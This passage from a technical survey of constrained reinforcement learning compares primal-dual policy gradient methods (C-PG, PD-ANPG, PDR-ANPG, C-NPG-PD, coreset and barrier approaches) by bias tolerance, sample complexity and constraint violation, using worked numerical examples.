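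In the example with fast and careful actions, the solution is $p=0.6+\mu$, so $\mu=0.05$ leaves the same shortfall of 0.05 that we saw for dual regularisation without entropy. A practical advantage of C-PG is that its cap on the multiplier does not depend on the Slater constant, so a user can set it without knowing the slack. With one constraint and an infinite horizon, the cap is $1/(\mu(1-\gamma))$, or 200 at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\mu=0.05$.

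C-PG handles several constraints and continuous states and actions, and its guarantee applies to the last iterate. Lu and colleagues list its rate as $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations for general policies, under compatible function approximation, Fisher non-degeneracy and coverage. They also list a rate of $\epsilon^{-2}$ in the tabular case but warn that it depends on potentially unbounded constants. The factor $1/p$ in the example is one such constant.

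Random behaviour is often unacceptable in a finished product, and Montenegro and colleagues cite reliability, safety and traceability as reasons to want a deterministic policy. Training still needs randomness to discover which actions are good. C-PG can add noise to each action (action-based exploration), or it can add noise to the policy's parameters, typically once per run, and follow the resulting deterministic policy (parameter-based exploration). In both cases the user switches the noise off after training. Montenegro and colleagues prove that the last iterate then converges to the best deterministic policy, given suitable conditions on the noise and the problem.

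How good that policy is depends on the available actions. If the agent can only choose fast or careful, the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint earns zero reward. But if the agent sets a throttle $a$ between 0 and 1, with reward $a$ and utility $1-a$, the deterministic choice $a=0.6$ earns the full 0.6.

Switching off the noise can also change the utility. Suppose the utility is $(1-a)^2$ and must be at least 0.2 on average, and the throttle $a$ has noise with standard deviation 0.2. Ignoring the limits on the throttle, the expected utility is $(1-a)^2+0.04$, where $a$ is now the average throttle. Training settles at an average throttle of 0.6, where the expected utility is exactly 0.2. Without noise, the utility drops to 0.16, which violates the constraint. If the utility were $1-a^2$, removing the noise would raise it. The noiseless policy therefore needs its own safety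 evaluation, and training with less noise makes the difference smaller.

D-PGPD instead trains a deterministic policy from the start, with entropy regularisation and a quadratic term on the multiplier. Montenegro and colleagues object that it relies on randomness in the environment for exploration and handles only one constraint. Its sample-based version needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-18}$ samples, or $10^{18}$ at $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants.

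### Fitting on a coreset

The trouble with transfer error is that the current policy chooses the data. Lu and colleagues instead fit the values on a coreset, a small fixed set of state-action pairs that they select before training. For each pair in the coreset, they compute the soft action value of the current policy and fit it to the features by weighted least squares. With the largest permitted step size, the new policy is simply

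$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\!\Big(\frac1\tau\,w^\top\phi(s,a)\Big).$$

The rest of their dual descent algorithm stays the same.

The choice of pairs comes from the theory of experimental design. Give the pairs weights $\varsigma$ that sum to one, and let $G=\sum\varsigma(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top$. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem of 1960 guarantees that at most $d(d+1)/2$ pairs, suitably chosen and weighted, are enough to make $\phi(s,a)^\top G^\dagger\phi(s,a)\le d$ at every state-action pair. With $d=100$ features, at most 5,050 pairs are needed, however many states there are.

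Suppose now that some linear function is within $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ of the true value at every state-action pair. (This worst-case error is what Lu and colleagues mean by bias.) A least-squares fit on the coreset then differs from that function by at most $\sqrt d\,\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ anywhere, so its total error is at most

$$\big(1+\sqrt d\,\big)\,\epsilon_{\text{bias}}.$$

With 100 features the amplification is 11. (Unfinished optimisation of the least-squares loss adds $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{opt}}}$ in the stated lemma. With one feature per pair, however, the extra error can reach $\sqrt{d\,\epsilon_{\text{opt}}}$, so this term seems to need the factor $\sqrt d$ as well.)

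Fitting a straight line with features $(1,x)$, where $x$ is between −1 and 1, shows the benefit of a coreset. The best coreset consists of the two endpoints with equal weight, and it amplifies errors by at most 2.4. If the data instead come from a policy that only produces $x=0.1$ and $x=-0.1$, errors of 0.01 in opposite directions change the slope by 0.1. The total error at $x=1$ can then be 0.11, eleven times the original error. However, a coreset cannot make up for missing features. In the two-state example, a single parameter cannot represent a preference for fast in A and careful in B, whatever data are used.

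The coreset depends only on the features, so the user can compute it once and reuse it for every multiplier. Lu and colleagues suggest the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which adds one pair at a time. In its basic form, the algorithm searches at each step for the pair that the current set covers worst. With $2^{100}$ states, this search requires structure in the features or a smaller pool of candidates.

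The result holds for any starting distribution, and Lu and colleagues describe it as free of coverage assumptions. But the method needs action values at the coreset pairs, including pairs the current policy never reaches. These values are easy to get from a simulator that can start anywhere. For a robot learning in the real world, some of the pairs may be unreachable or unsafe to try.

### How much bias the last-iterate results tolerate

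A last-iterate theorem for a restricted policy class guarantees accuracy $\epsilon$ only if the bias is below some power of $\epsilon$. The exponents vary widely, but most follow from short calculations.

PDR-ANPG, the method in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2024), uses the same two regularisers as RPG-PD, with a single weight $\tau$. Its analysis tracks the same kind of squared distance $\Phi_k$ to the regularised solution, which obeys

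$$\Phi_{k+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)\,\Phi_k+\eta\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\text{terms that smaller steps and a better regression reduce}.$$

The bias keeps $\Phi$ from falling below about $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}/\tau$. The error in the values is the square root of this lower limit, plus a term of order $\tau$ from the regularisation. These two terms are equal at $\tau=\epsilon_{\text{bias}}^{1/6}$, so the final error is of order $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}^{1/6}$, and accuracy $\epsilon$ requires $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}\le\epsilon^6$. RPG-PD sets $\tau$ to order $\epsilon^2$, and the same calculation gives its published tolerance of $\epsilon^8$ for $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$.

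For the coreset method, the conversions used in the tabular analysis turn an error $E$ in the soft values into an error of order $E/(\tau^2\mu)$ in the final policy's values. With $\tau=\mu=\epsilon$, this stays below $\epsilon$ if $E\le\epsilon^4$. If $E$ meets this bound and the least-squares loss is within $\epsilon^8$ of its minimum, the method takes $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ gradient evaluations, as in the tabular case, with one policy step per multiplier step. Lu and colleagues also list a log-linear version of their augmented Lagrangian method, which takes $\epsilon^{-6}$ evaluations and requires the bias to be at most $\epsilon^{16}$.

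Lu and colleagues present $\epsilon^4$ as an improvement on all of these, but the exponents are not directly comparable. Lu and colleagues define bias as an error in a single value, while PDR-ANPG and RPG-PD use mean squared errors. The next table therefore converts the tolerances into a typical error per value, omitting constants. It includes NPG-PD's averaged guarantee for comparison.

| Method | Measure of bias | Tolerance | At $\epsilon=0.1$ | Error per value at $\epsilon=0.1$ | Accuracy if the error per value is 0.01 |
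|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD, averaged | mean square | $\epsilon^2$ | $10^{-2}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| PDR-ANPG | mean square | $\epsilon^6$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| RPG-PD | mean square | $\epsilon^8$ | $10^{-8}$ | 0.0001 | 0.32 |
| Coreset method | worst case | $\epsilon^4$ | $10^{-4}$ | 0.0001 | 0.32 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | mean square assumed here | $\epsilon^{16}$ | $10^{-16}$ | 0.00000001 | 0.56 |

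On this scale, the coreset method needs the same accuracy per value as RPG-PD, and PDR-ANPG tolerates ten times as much error. However, PDR-ANPG requires Fisher non-degeneracy, so its theorem does not cover log-linear policies. The coreset method is subject to an additional factor of $1+\sqrt d$, and it needs its accuracy at every state-action pair, including those that no sensible policy visits. The mean-square results have a different requirement, which neither implies nor follows from this one. They need a good fit only where the best policy goes, but the fit must come from a regression on other data.

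These limits are extremely demanding for neural networks. At $\gamma=0.9$, where values run up to 10, an error of 0.0001 is one part in 100,000. To check a value that precisely for a single state and action, estimating the mean return to within a standard error of 0.0001 would take 100 million runs if the return has a standard deviation of 1. The augmented Lagrangian limit is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to resolve in values near 10, where neighbouring numbers are about 0.000001 apart.

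*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* cites work showing that the bias is small for wide networks, but at $\epsilon=0.1$ it would have to be about one in a million. The coreset theorem also needs fixed features, whereas a network's features change as it learns. The theorem could cover a network in which only the output weights are trained. With 256 units in the last hidden layer, the coreset would have up to 32,896 pairs, and errors could grow by a factor of 17.

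## Estimating the updates from samples

Without a known model of the environment, the learner has to estimate the advantages, the natural gradient direction and the constraint slack $V_g-b$ from runs of its own policy.

### One sampled iteration

Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, use runs of random length. After each step, the run continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops. Step $t$ therefore takes place with probability $\gamma^t$, and the plain sum of the rewards has the discounted value as its expectation. One iteration goes as follows:

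1. Follow the current policy from the starting distribution until the run stops. The last state-action pair, $(\hat s,\hat a)$, is a draw from the occupancy measure.
2. Start a second run from $(\hat s,\hat a)$. Its total reward and total utility estimate $Q_r$ and $Q_g$.
3. Start a third run from $\hat s$ with a fresh action to estimate $V_r$ and $V_g$. Subtract these from the results of step 2 to get the advantages, and combine them as $\hat A_L=\hat A_r+\lambda\hat A_g$.
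4. With $x=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\hat a\mid\hat s)$, take a stochastic gradient step on the natural gradient regression, using the gradient estimate $\hat G(w)=xx^\top w-\hat A_L\,x/(1-\gamma)$.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with new runs, $H$ times in all, and average the later values of $w$.
6. Estimate the slack from one more run by adding up $g(s,a)-(1-\gamma)b$ over its steps.
7. Add $\eta w$ to the policy parameters, subtract $\zeta$ times the estimated slack from $\lambda$, and project $\lambda$ onto its interval.

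At $\gamma=0.9$ a run lasts ten steps on average, so each gradient estimate takes about 30 environment steps. Steps 2 and 3 also require restarting from $\hat s$, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot.

### Bias and noise

An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions differs from the true value. Noise is the variation around that average. Stopping every run after a fixed number of steps causes bias because it leaves out later rewards. At $\gamma=0.9$, a limit of 50 steps can miss up to 0.05. Stopping the regression early and using a policy class that cannot fit the advantages also cause bias. Random actions, transitions and run lengths cause noise.

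As an example of the noise, suppose the agent chooses repeatedly between fast and careful, with $\gamma=0.9$ and the threshold scaled up to 4. A policy that plays fast 60% of the time meets the threshold exactly, and its slack estimate from one run has a standard deviation of 1.55. Subtracting the whole threshold of 4 at the end of the run, instead of 0.4 at each step, would raise the standard deviation to 4.1 because the run lengths vary. The same accuracy would then take seven times as many runs.

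The multiplier accumulates this noise because it is essentially a running sum of slack estimates. An error stays in the sum until later updates offset it, and until then the policy trains with the wrong multiplier. Mondal and Aggarwal set the multiplier's step size to $2/(\xi\sqrt T)$ for $T$ updates. In the example $\xi=6$, so with $T=10{,}000$ the noise in one estimate typically moves $\lambda$ by 0.005. If the policy stayed fixed, these moves would add up to about 0.5 by the end of training, although the correct multiplier is only 1. A longer run would not reduce this figure, because the additional updates would cancel the effect of the smaller step size. In practice, the policy responds to changes in the multiplier and counteracts them.

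Noise also biases the multiplier upward when the policy satisfies the constraint with slack. Exact updates would keep the multiplier at 0, but noisy ones sometimes raise it and can never take it below 0. The multiplier is then positive on average, and the policy earns less reward in exchange for more utility than the constraint requires.

Noise weakens the averaged guarantees much less than bias does. The proof expands the square of the multiplier update, which contains $2\zeta\lambda_t$ times the estimated slack and $\zeta^2$ times the squared estimate. Because $\lambda_t$ is fixed before the new run begins, zero-mean noise averages out of the first term and remains only in the second, which shrinks with the step size. A bias stays in the first term at every update, and smaller steps do not reduce its effect on the final bound.

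### From $\epsilon^{-6}$ to $\epsilon^{-2}$

NPG-PD needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ policy updates for its averaged guarantee, and the total number of samples scales as this number times the samples needed for each regression. The error bound for restricted policy classes contains $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{est}}}$, so the estimation error must be of order $\epsilon^2$. If the estimation error falls as $1/\sqrt H$ with $H$ samples, each regression needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples and the total is of order $\epsilon^{-6}$. If it falls as $1/H$, the total is of order $\epsilon^{-4}$.

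These are the two orders published for NPG-PD with general policies, the first in 2020 and the second in the journal version. Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to a stochastic gradient method that no longer requires bounded value estimates. A conservative variant of NPG-PD, in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also reached $\epsilon^{-4}$.

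Mondal and Aggarwal reduced the total to

$$\tilde O\big((1-\gamma)^{-7}\epsilon^{-2}\big)$$

environment transitions with PD-ANPG, whose A stands for "accelerated". It solves the regression with a form of stochastic gradient descent that has momentum. The method keeps two vectors, $w$ and $v$, and updates them from a point $y$ between them:

$$y=c_1w+(1-c_1)v,\qquad w\leftarrow y-s_1\hat G(y),\qquad v\leftarrow c_2y+(1-c_2)v-s_2\hat G(y).$$

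The policy step uses the average of $w$ over the second half of the loop.

The better rate also depends on how the error in the direction $w$ is analyzed. Earlier proofs required the whole error, including the noise, to be small. Mondal and Aggarwal show that the dominant term contains only the bias, while the noise enters through $\eta\,\mathbb E\|w\|^2$, which is small because the policy's step size $\eta$ is small. To bound the bias, they take expectations of the updates above. The updates are linear and the gradient estimates are unbiased, so the expected values of $w$ and $v$ evolve exactly as they would with exact gradients. The bias therefore shrinks exponentially in $H$, and a loop of length $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is enough.

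Suppose a one-parameter regression without momentum has a correct direction of 1, the search starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and each gradient has noise of standard deviation 1. After ten steps the bias is 0.001, but the noise in the result still has a standard deviation of 0.58. Reducing the noise to 0.001 as well would take on the order of a million samples.

The number of gradient estimates needed per policy update, $H$, grows logarithmically as the bias bound shrinks, but with a large constant. The bound is proportional to $\exp(-\mu_FH/(40G^2))$, where $G$ bounds the length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ and $\mu_F$ is the Fisher non-degeneracy constant. With $d$ parameters, $\mu_F$ is at most $G^2/d$, because the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix add up to at most $G^2$. Each tenfold reduction in the bound therefore requires at least $92d$ additional gradient estimates per policy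 update, or 92,000 for a policy with 1,000 parameters.

The guarantee also allows surpluses in some training runs to offset violations in others, because it bounds the expected value of the average violation without taking the positive part first. If half of all runs had an average shortfall of 0.2 and the other half a surplus of 0.2, the expected violation would be zero. The journal theorem for NPG-PD prevents this cancellation by taking the positive part within each run.

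At $\epsilon=0.1$, a rate of $\epsilon^{-4}$ corresponds to roughly 10,000 trajectories and a rate of $\epsilon^{-2}$ to roughly 100. Halving $\epsilon$ raises these to 160,000 and 400. These figures omit all constants, so they are useful only for seeing how the number of samples grows. In the repeated fast and careful example, just measuring one policy's slack to a standard error of 0.1 takes 240 runs. The factor $(1-\gamma)^{-7}$ is ten million at $\gamma=0.9$, so PD-ANPG's rate at $\epsilon=0.1$ comes to a billion transitions, or about 100 million runs of ten steps.

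### A last-iterate method for general policies

PD-ANPG's guarantee is for an average over training. Mondal and Aggarwal's second method, PDR-ANPG from *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, obtains a single final policy by regularising both the policy and the multiplier with the same weight $\tau$. It has the same inner and outer loops as PD-ANPG, with $\eta$ as the step size for both variables and a multiplier update of

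$$\lambda\leftarrow\mathcal P_\Lambda\big((1-\eta\tau)\lambda-\eta\,\widehat{(V_g-b)}\big),\qquad \Lambda=\Big[0,\frac{4}{(1-\gamma)\xi}\Big].$$

The entropy term requires a different sampling routine because its bonus is unbounded, so a rare action can produce an arbitrarily large advantage. PDR-ANPG therefore starts a separate run from $\hat s$ for every available action, instead of for one sampled action, and weights the results by the action probabilities. This weighting keeps the variance bounded. For example, an action with probability $e^{-20}$ has a bonus of 20, whose square is 400, but it contributes less than 0.000001 to the weighted mean square. The number of runs per gradient estimate grows with the number of actions, so this routine cannot be used with continuous actions.

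With transfer error $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ (measured here on the regularised best policy), the theorem sets

$$\tau=\max\{\epsilon,\epsilon_{\text{bias}}^{1/6}\},\qquad \eta=\epsilon^2\tau,\qquad H=\frac{40G^2}{\mu_F}\log\frac{1}{\tau\epsilon^2},$$

and uses about $1/(\epsilon\tau)^2$ policy updates. (The printed theorem has exactly $2/(\epsilon\tau)^2$ updates. That reduces the initial distance to the solution by a factor of only $e^2$, so the count needs an additional factor of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The stated rate already hides logarithms and does not change.) The final policy's expected optimality gap and expected violation are then both of order $\epsilon+\epsilon_{\text{bias}}^{1/6}$, and the number of samples is

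$$\tilde O\big(\epsilon^{-2}\min\{\epsilon^{-2},\,\epsilon_{\text{bias}}^{-1/3}\}\big).$$

The sample count falls as the bias rises, which seems backwards until we look at the accuracy. The next table leaves out constants and logarithms:

| $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ | Samples at $\epsilon=0.1$ | Final error | Samples at $\epsilon=0.01$ | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 100,000,000 | 0.01 |
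| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 1,000,000 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.42 | 100,000 | 0.33 |

A larger bias requires stronger regularisation, which makes training faster but less accurate. In the bottom row, using a hundred times as many samples reduces the error only from 0.42 to 0.33. The $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate for biased policy classes therefore describes how fast the error approaches a floor. Reaching any desired accuracy requires zero bias, and the rate is then $\epsilon^{-4}$.

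Zero bias is hard to combine with the theorem's other conditions. A tabular softmax policy has zero bias but, like other log-linear policies, violates Fisher non-degeneracy. The constants are large too. With one parameter, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and the most favourable ratio $G^2/\mu_F=1$, the settings above (with the extra logarithm) require about 46,000 policy updates and 500 million environment steps.

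### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, bound the number of samples any algorithm needs for problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions. They assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair. The returned policy may fall short of the constraint threshold by $\epsilon$ under relaxed feasibility, but not at all under strict feasibility. In both cases its reward must be within $\epsilon$ of the best constrained reward, with high probability.

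Their algorithm does not use policy gradients. It draws the same number of next states for every pair, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and solves the estimated problem by dual descent. For relaxed feasibility it lowers the threshold slightly, and for strict feasibility it raises it. The output is a mixture policy. The numbers of simulator calls are

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}\Big)\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde O\Big(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\xi^2\epsilon^2}\Big)\ \text{(strict)}.$$

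No algorithm can improve on these sample counts in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors. The relaxed count matches the known lower bound for MDPs without constraints, and Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the strict count.

The strict problem is harder because a small error in estimating utility can make the best policy look infeasible. Choosing another policy can reduce the reward by as much as the multiplier times the error, and the multiplier can be as large as $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$. To keep the loss below $\epsilon$, an algorithm must estimate the utility to within about $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\xi$. At $\gamma=0.9$, $\xi=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this means an accuracy of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which takes a hundred times as many samples. With ten states and two actions, the relaxed problem needs two million samples and the strict problem needs 200 million, ignoring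 constants and logarithms.

PD-ANPG matches the exponent of $1/\epsilon$ in the theoretical lower bound, as Mondal and Aggarwal write, but the bound they list is for strict feasibility, while their theorem allows a violation of $\epsilon$. Compared with the lower bound for relaxed feasibility, PD-ANPG's dependence on the horizon is worse by a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, or 10,000 at $\gamma=0.9$. The numbers of states and actions don't appear in their rate, but with one parameter per state-action pair, $\mu_F$ is at most $G^2/(SA)$, so the problem's size still affects the constants.

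*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) extends the comparison to other settings by proving a general theorem for primal-dual methods that call an ordinary MDP solver. For a problem with few states, the theorem gives the same two rates that Vaswani and colleagues obtained. This corollary requires $\epsilon \le (1-\gamma)^2$, which excludes $\epsilon=0.1$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

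*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) drops the assumption of a simulator. The learner plays episodes of $H$ steps and sees only the states it reaches. To encourage exploration, it adds bonuses to the estimated rewards and utilities of rarely tried actions. It updates its model of the environment only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step of the episode has doubled, because frequent updates would make the estimation errors harder to control. With one constraint, the learner needs $\tilde O(SAH^3/\epsilon^2)$ episodes for relaxed feasibility and $\tilde O(SAH^5/(\xi^2\epsilon^2))$ for strict feasibility.

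Liu and colleagues conclude that learning online is as easy as learning with a simulator. The relaxed rate matches a lower bound for episodic learning without constraints. For the strict rate, they compare against the discounted lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $H$. This match is an analogy between two settings, because that bound counts single simulator calls, whereas an episode contains $H$ steps.

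The guarantees in the next table require different kinds of access to the environment. The orders leave out logarithmic factors and, in the first and third rows, the horizon factor.

| Method | Access to the environment | Shortfall allowed | Order | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD, journal version | runs from a chosen starting distribution | $\epsilon$ on average, plus bias | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | trajectories |
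| PD-ANPG | runs that can restart from a sampled state | $\epsilon$ on average, plus bias | $(1-\gamma)^{-7}\epsilon^{-2}$ | transitions |
| PDR-ANPG, no bias | the same, with a restart for every action | $\epsilon$ for the final policy | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | transitions |
| Vaswani and colleagues, relaxed | any state-action pair on request | $\epsilon$ | $SA(1-\gamma)^{-3}\epsilon^{-2}$ | simulator calls |
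| Vaswani and colleagues, strict | any state-action pair on request | none | $SA(1-\gamma)^{-5}\xi^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$ | simulator calls |
| Liu and colleagues, relaxed | ordinary episodes | $\epsilon$ | $SAH^3\epsilon^{-2}$ | episodes |
| Liu and colleagues, strict | ordinary episodes | none | $SAH^5\xi^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$ | episodes |

The model-based methods have better guarantees, but they store an estimate for every state-action pair, so they cannot replace policy gradient methods when there are too many states to list.

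### Long-run averages and mixing time

A network controller that runs indefinitely may be evaluated by its undiscounted long-run average throughput and connectivity. One approach replaces each average with a discounted total, with $\gamma$ very close to 1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets $1-\gamma$ proportional to $\epsilon\xi$ and proves a strict-feasibility guarantee with a sample size of order $1/(\epsilon^2\xi^2)$, times problem-dependent constants and logarithms.

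Actor-critic methods usually estimate the long-run averages directly, which makes the starting state a source of bias. For example, a machine that is either safe (utility 1) or unsafe (utility 0) and switches state with probability 0.1 at each step has a long-run average utility of 0.5. If every run begins in the safe state, however, the average over ten steps has an expected value of 0.72. If the constraint requires a utility of at least 0.6, this policy would appear to satisfy it, and the multiplier would fall when it should rise. Averaging over more ten-step runs would not remove this bias.

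The mixing time measures how long the starting state influences later states. It is the number of steps after which the state distribution, from any starting state, differs from the long-run distribution by at most 1/4 in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). Here it is 4 steps, but it would be 35 if the machine switched with probability 0.01. Some methods reduce the bias by discarding most of the samples so that the rest are far apart in time. But choosing how many to discard requires the mixing time, which is usually unknown and changes with the policy.

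Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation avoids this problem. Let $X_n$ be the average over the first $n$ steps of a run. The method draws a level $U$ that equals $u$ with probability $2^{-u}$ and computes

$$\hat X=X_1+2^U\big(X_{2^U}-X_{2^{U-1}}\big),$$

or just $X_1$ if $2^U$ exceeds a limit $n_{\max}$. The factor $2^U$ cancels the probability of drawing that level, so the expected value is the sum $X_1+(X_2-X_1)+(X_4-X_2)+\cdots$, in which everything cancels except the longest average. With $n_{\max}=1{,}024$, the estimate for the machine has an expected value of 0.502, and a run takes only about ten steps on average. The occasional long runs get large weights and make the estimate noisy, but the variance grows only logarithmically with $n_{\max}$. Since the averaged guarantees tolerate noise better than bias, this is a good trade.

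Naskar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, apply the idea twice. Their method estimates action values with a neural network, the critic, which adds a second source of bias because its training stops after finitely many steps. They prove that the critic's squared bias falls at least as fast as one over the number of training steps. With a budget of $n$ transitions, the policy updates need a squared bias of order $1/n$, so each of roughly $n$ updates would need about $n$ critic steps. They therefore also randomise the length of critic training, using the same cancellation. At $n=10^6$, their formula gives a base length of 56, and with a limit of one million critic steps the expected length is 784 steps.

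The result is that the averaged optimality gap and the averaged violation are both

$$\tilde O\big(n^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{app}}}\big)$$

after an expected $\tilde O(n)$ transitions, where $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the critic's approximation error. This holds with high probability over the critic's initial weights. The best earlier rate for neural critics in this setting was $n^{-1/4}$. Leaving aside the approximation errors, halving the error now takes about four times as many transitions instead of sixteen. The algorithm doesn't need to know the mixing time, although the size of the bound still depends on it.

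Naskar and Aggarwal count only transitions, not computation or memory. Their proof uses a critic wide enough to behave almost like a linear model around its initial weights, and the required width grows in proportion to $n$. With a million transitions and a proportionality constant of 1, each matrix between two hidden layers would contain $10^{12}$ weights. The theorem also assumes that every stationary policy eventually visits every state, so it does not cover machines that can break down permanently. It further assumes Fisher non-degeneracy, which Naskar and Aggarwal note is satisfied by a softmax table if all action probabilities and long-run state frequencies stay above a fixed positive level.

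Users can check for mixing bias by freezing the policy and estimating its utility from runs of increasing length. If the estimates only become less scattered as the runs get longer, the problem was noise. If their average drifts, the shorter runs were biased, and training on more of them would not have corrected the multiplier.

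## Satisfying the constraint exactly, after and during training

Sampling noise, regularisation and unfinished training can all leave a policy short of its threshold, and most of the guarantees so far accept a shortfall of size $\epsilon$. A user who cannot accept any shortfall may be asking for one of two things. A manufacturer that trains in a simulator needs the policy it ships to meet the constraint, whatever happened in the simulator. An operator that trains on a working power grid needs every policy along the way to meet it. The second demand is harder because the learner must stay safe while it still knows little about the environment. (Both demands concern the expected total, so single runs can still fall short.)

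### Raising the threshold

If an algorithm may miss its threshold by up to $\kappa$, the simplest remedy is to give it the threshold $b+\kappa$ instead of $b$. Occupancy measures show what this costs. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy with margin $\xi$. Average its occupancy measure with that of the best constrained policy, putting weight $\kappa/\xi$ on $\bar\pi$. The result has a utility of at least $b+\kappa$, and its reward falls short of $V_r^\star$ by

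$$\frac{\kappa}{\xi}\big(V_r^\star-V_r^{\bar\pi}(\rho)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\kappa}{(1-\gamma)\,\xi}.$$

In the example with fast and careful actions, a margin of $\kappa=0.05$ reduces the reward by 0.05, because the best reward at a threshold of 0.45 is 0.55.

The margin $\kappa$ cannot exceed $\xi$, the largest amount by which any policy exceeds the original threshold, because no policy would then meet the raised one. Smaller margins also cause problems because they reduce the Slater constant to $\xi-\kappa$. At $\kappa=\xi/2$, the bound on the optimal multiplier doubles, so the multiplier's interval needs to be twice as long.

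A margin reduces the reward much less when it cancels an existing bias. With both regularisers at 0.05, the regularised method settled at a utility of 0.352. Raising the required utility from 0.40 to 0.45 moves the resting point to $p\approx0.599$, where the utility is about 0.401 and the reward is only about 0.001 below the best possible. The shortfall from dual regularisation is $\mu\lambda\approx0.049$, which the margin of 0.05 just covers. A user who does not know $\lambda$ can set the margin using an upper bound on it. Here the Slater bound of 1 gives $\kappa=0.05$.

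A margin this tight is almost impossible to confirm by testing. A tester needs nearly a million plays for a surplus of 0.001 to equal two standard errors, but only about 400 for a policy with $p=0.55$, which has a surplus of 0.05.

### The conservative NPG-PD method

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to NPG-PD with sampled gradients and general smooth policies. The resulting method, C-NPG-PD, changes only the multiplier step:

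$$\lambda\leftarrow\mathcal P_\Lambda\big(\lambda-\eta_2(\hat V_g-b-\kappa)\big).$$

For one constraint and $T$ updates, the theorem sets

$$\kappa=\xi\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\xi(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\,\xi\sqrt T}+\frac{2\xi}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ collects the errors from sampling and unfinished optimisation. The average utility over training is then at least $b$, and the average optimality gap is of order $\epsilon$ plus terms for the restricted policy class. The theorem assumes Fisher non-degeneracy and a policy class that comes close to every stationary policy.

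The third term of $\kappa$ is a problem when there is little slack. It stays below $\xi$ only if $T$ exceeds $4/((1-\gamma)^2\xi^4)$. At $\gamma=0.9$, that is 400 updates for $\xi=1$ and four million for $\xi=0.1$. The total number of trajectories is of order

$$\frac{1}{\xi^4(1-\gamma)^8\epsilon^4}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $\xi=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this comes to $10^{12}$ without constants, and with $\xi=0.1$ it is ten thousand times larger.

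Zero violation here means zero violation on average over all training policies. The learner that alternates between $p=0.3$ and $p=0.9$ would meet this condition, so the guarantee applies only to the mixture policy. In a test on a random CMDP with ten states and five actions, a margin of 0.5 removed the violation within 7,000 iterations, while NPG-PD without a margin still violated the constraint. The reward converged at a similar speed in both runs.

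Adding a margin to the constraint threshold lets a last-iterate method produce a single policy with no violation. If a theorem bounds the final shortfall by $\epsilon$, a margin of $\epsilon$ guarantees that the policy satisfies the original constraint, as long as the raised threshold remains attainable. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) lists a sample-based version of RPG-PD for log-linear policies that has this property. Its sample complexity is $\tilde O(\epsilon^{-14})$, or $10^{14}$ samples at $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

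### A barrier at the edge of the safe set

A raised threshold does not make training safe, because primal-dual methods can still violate the constraint while the multiplier catches up. Ni and Kamgarpour instead keep every policy inside the safe set with a logarithmic barrier. For one constraint, the policy maximises

$$B_\eta(\theta)=V_r^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)+\eta\log\big(V_g^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)-b\big),$$

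where $\eta>0$ is the barrier weight. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as the slack $V_g-b$ tends to zero. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla B_\eta=\nabla V_r+\frac{\eta}{V_g-b}\,\nabla V_g.$$

This is the gradient of the Lagrangian with the multiplier $\eta/(V_g-b)$. The method has no separate multiplier to update, because the slack determines the weight on utility. In the two-action example with $\eta=0.05$, the weights are:

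| $p$ | Slack | Weight on utility | Direction of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 | towards fast |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | towards fast |
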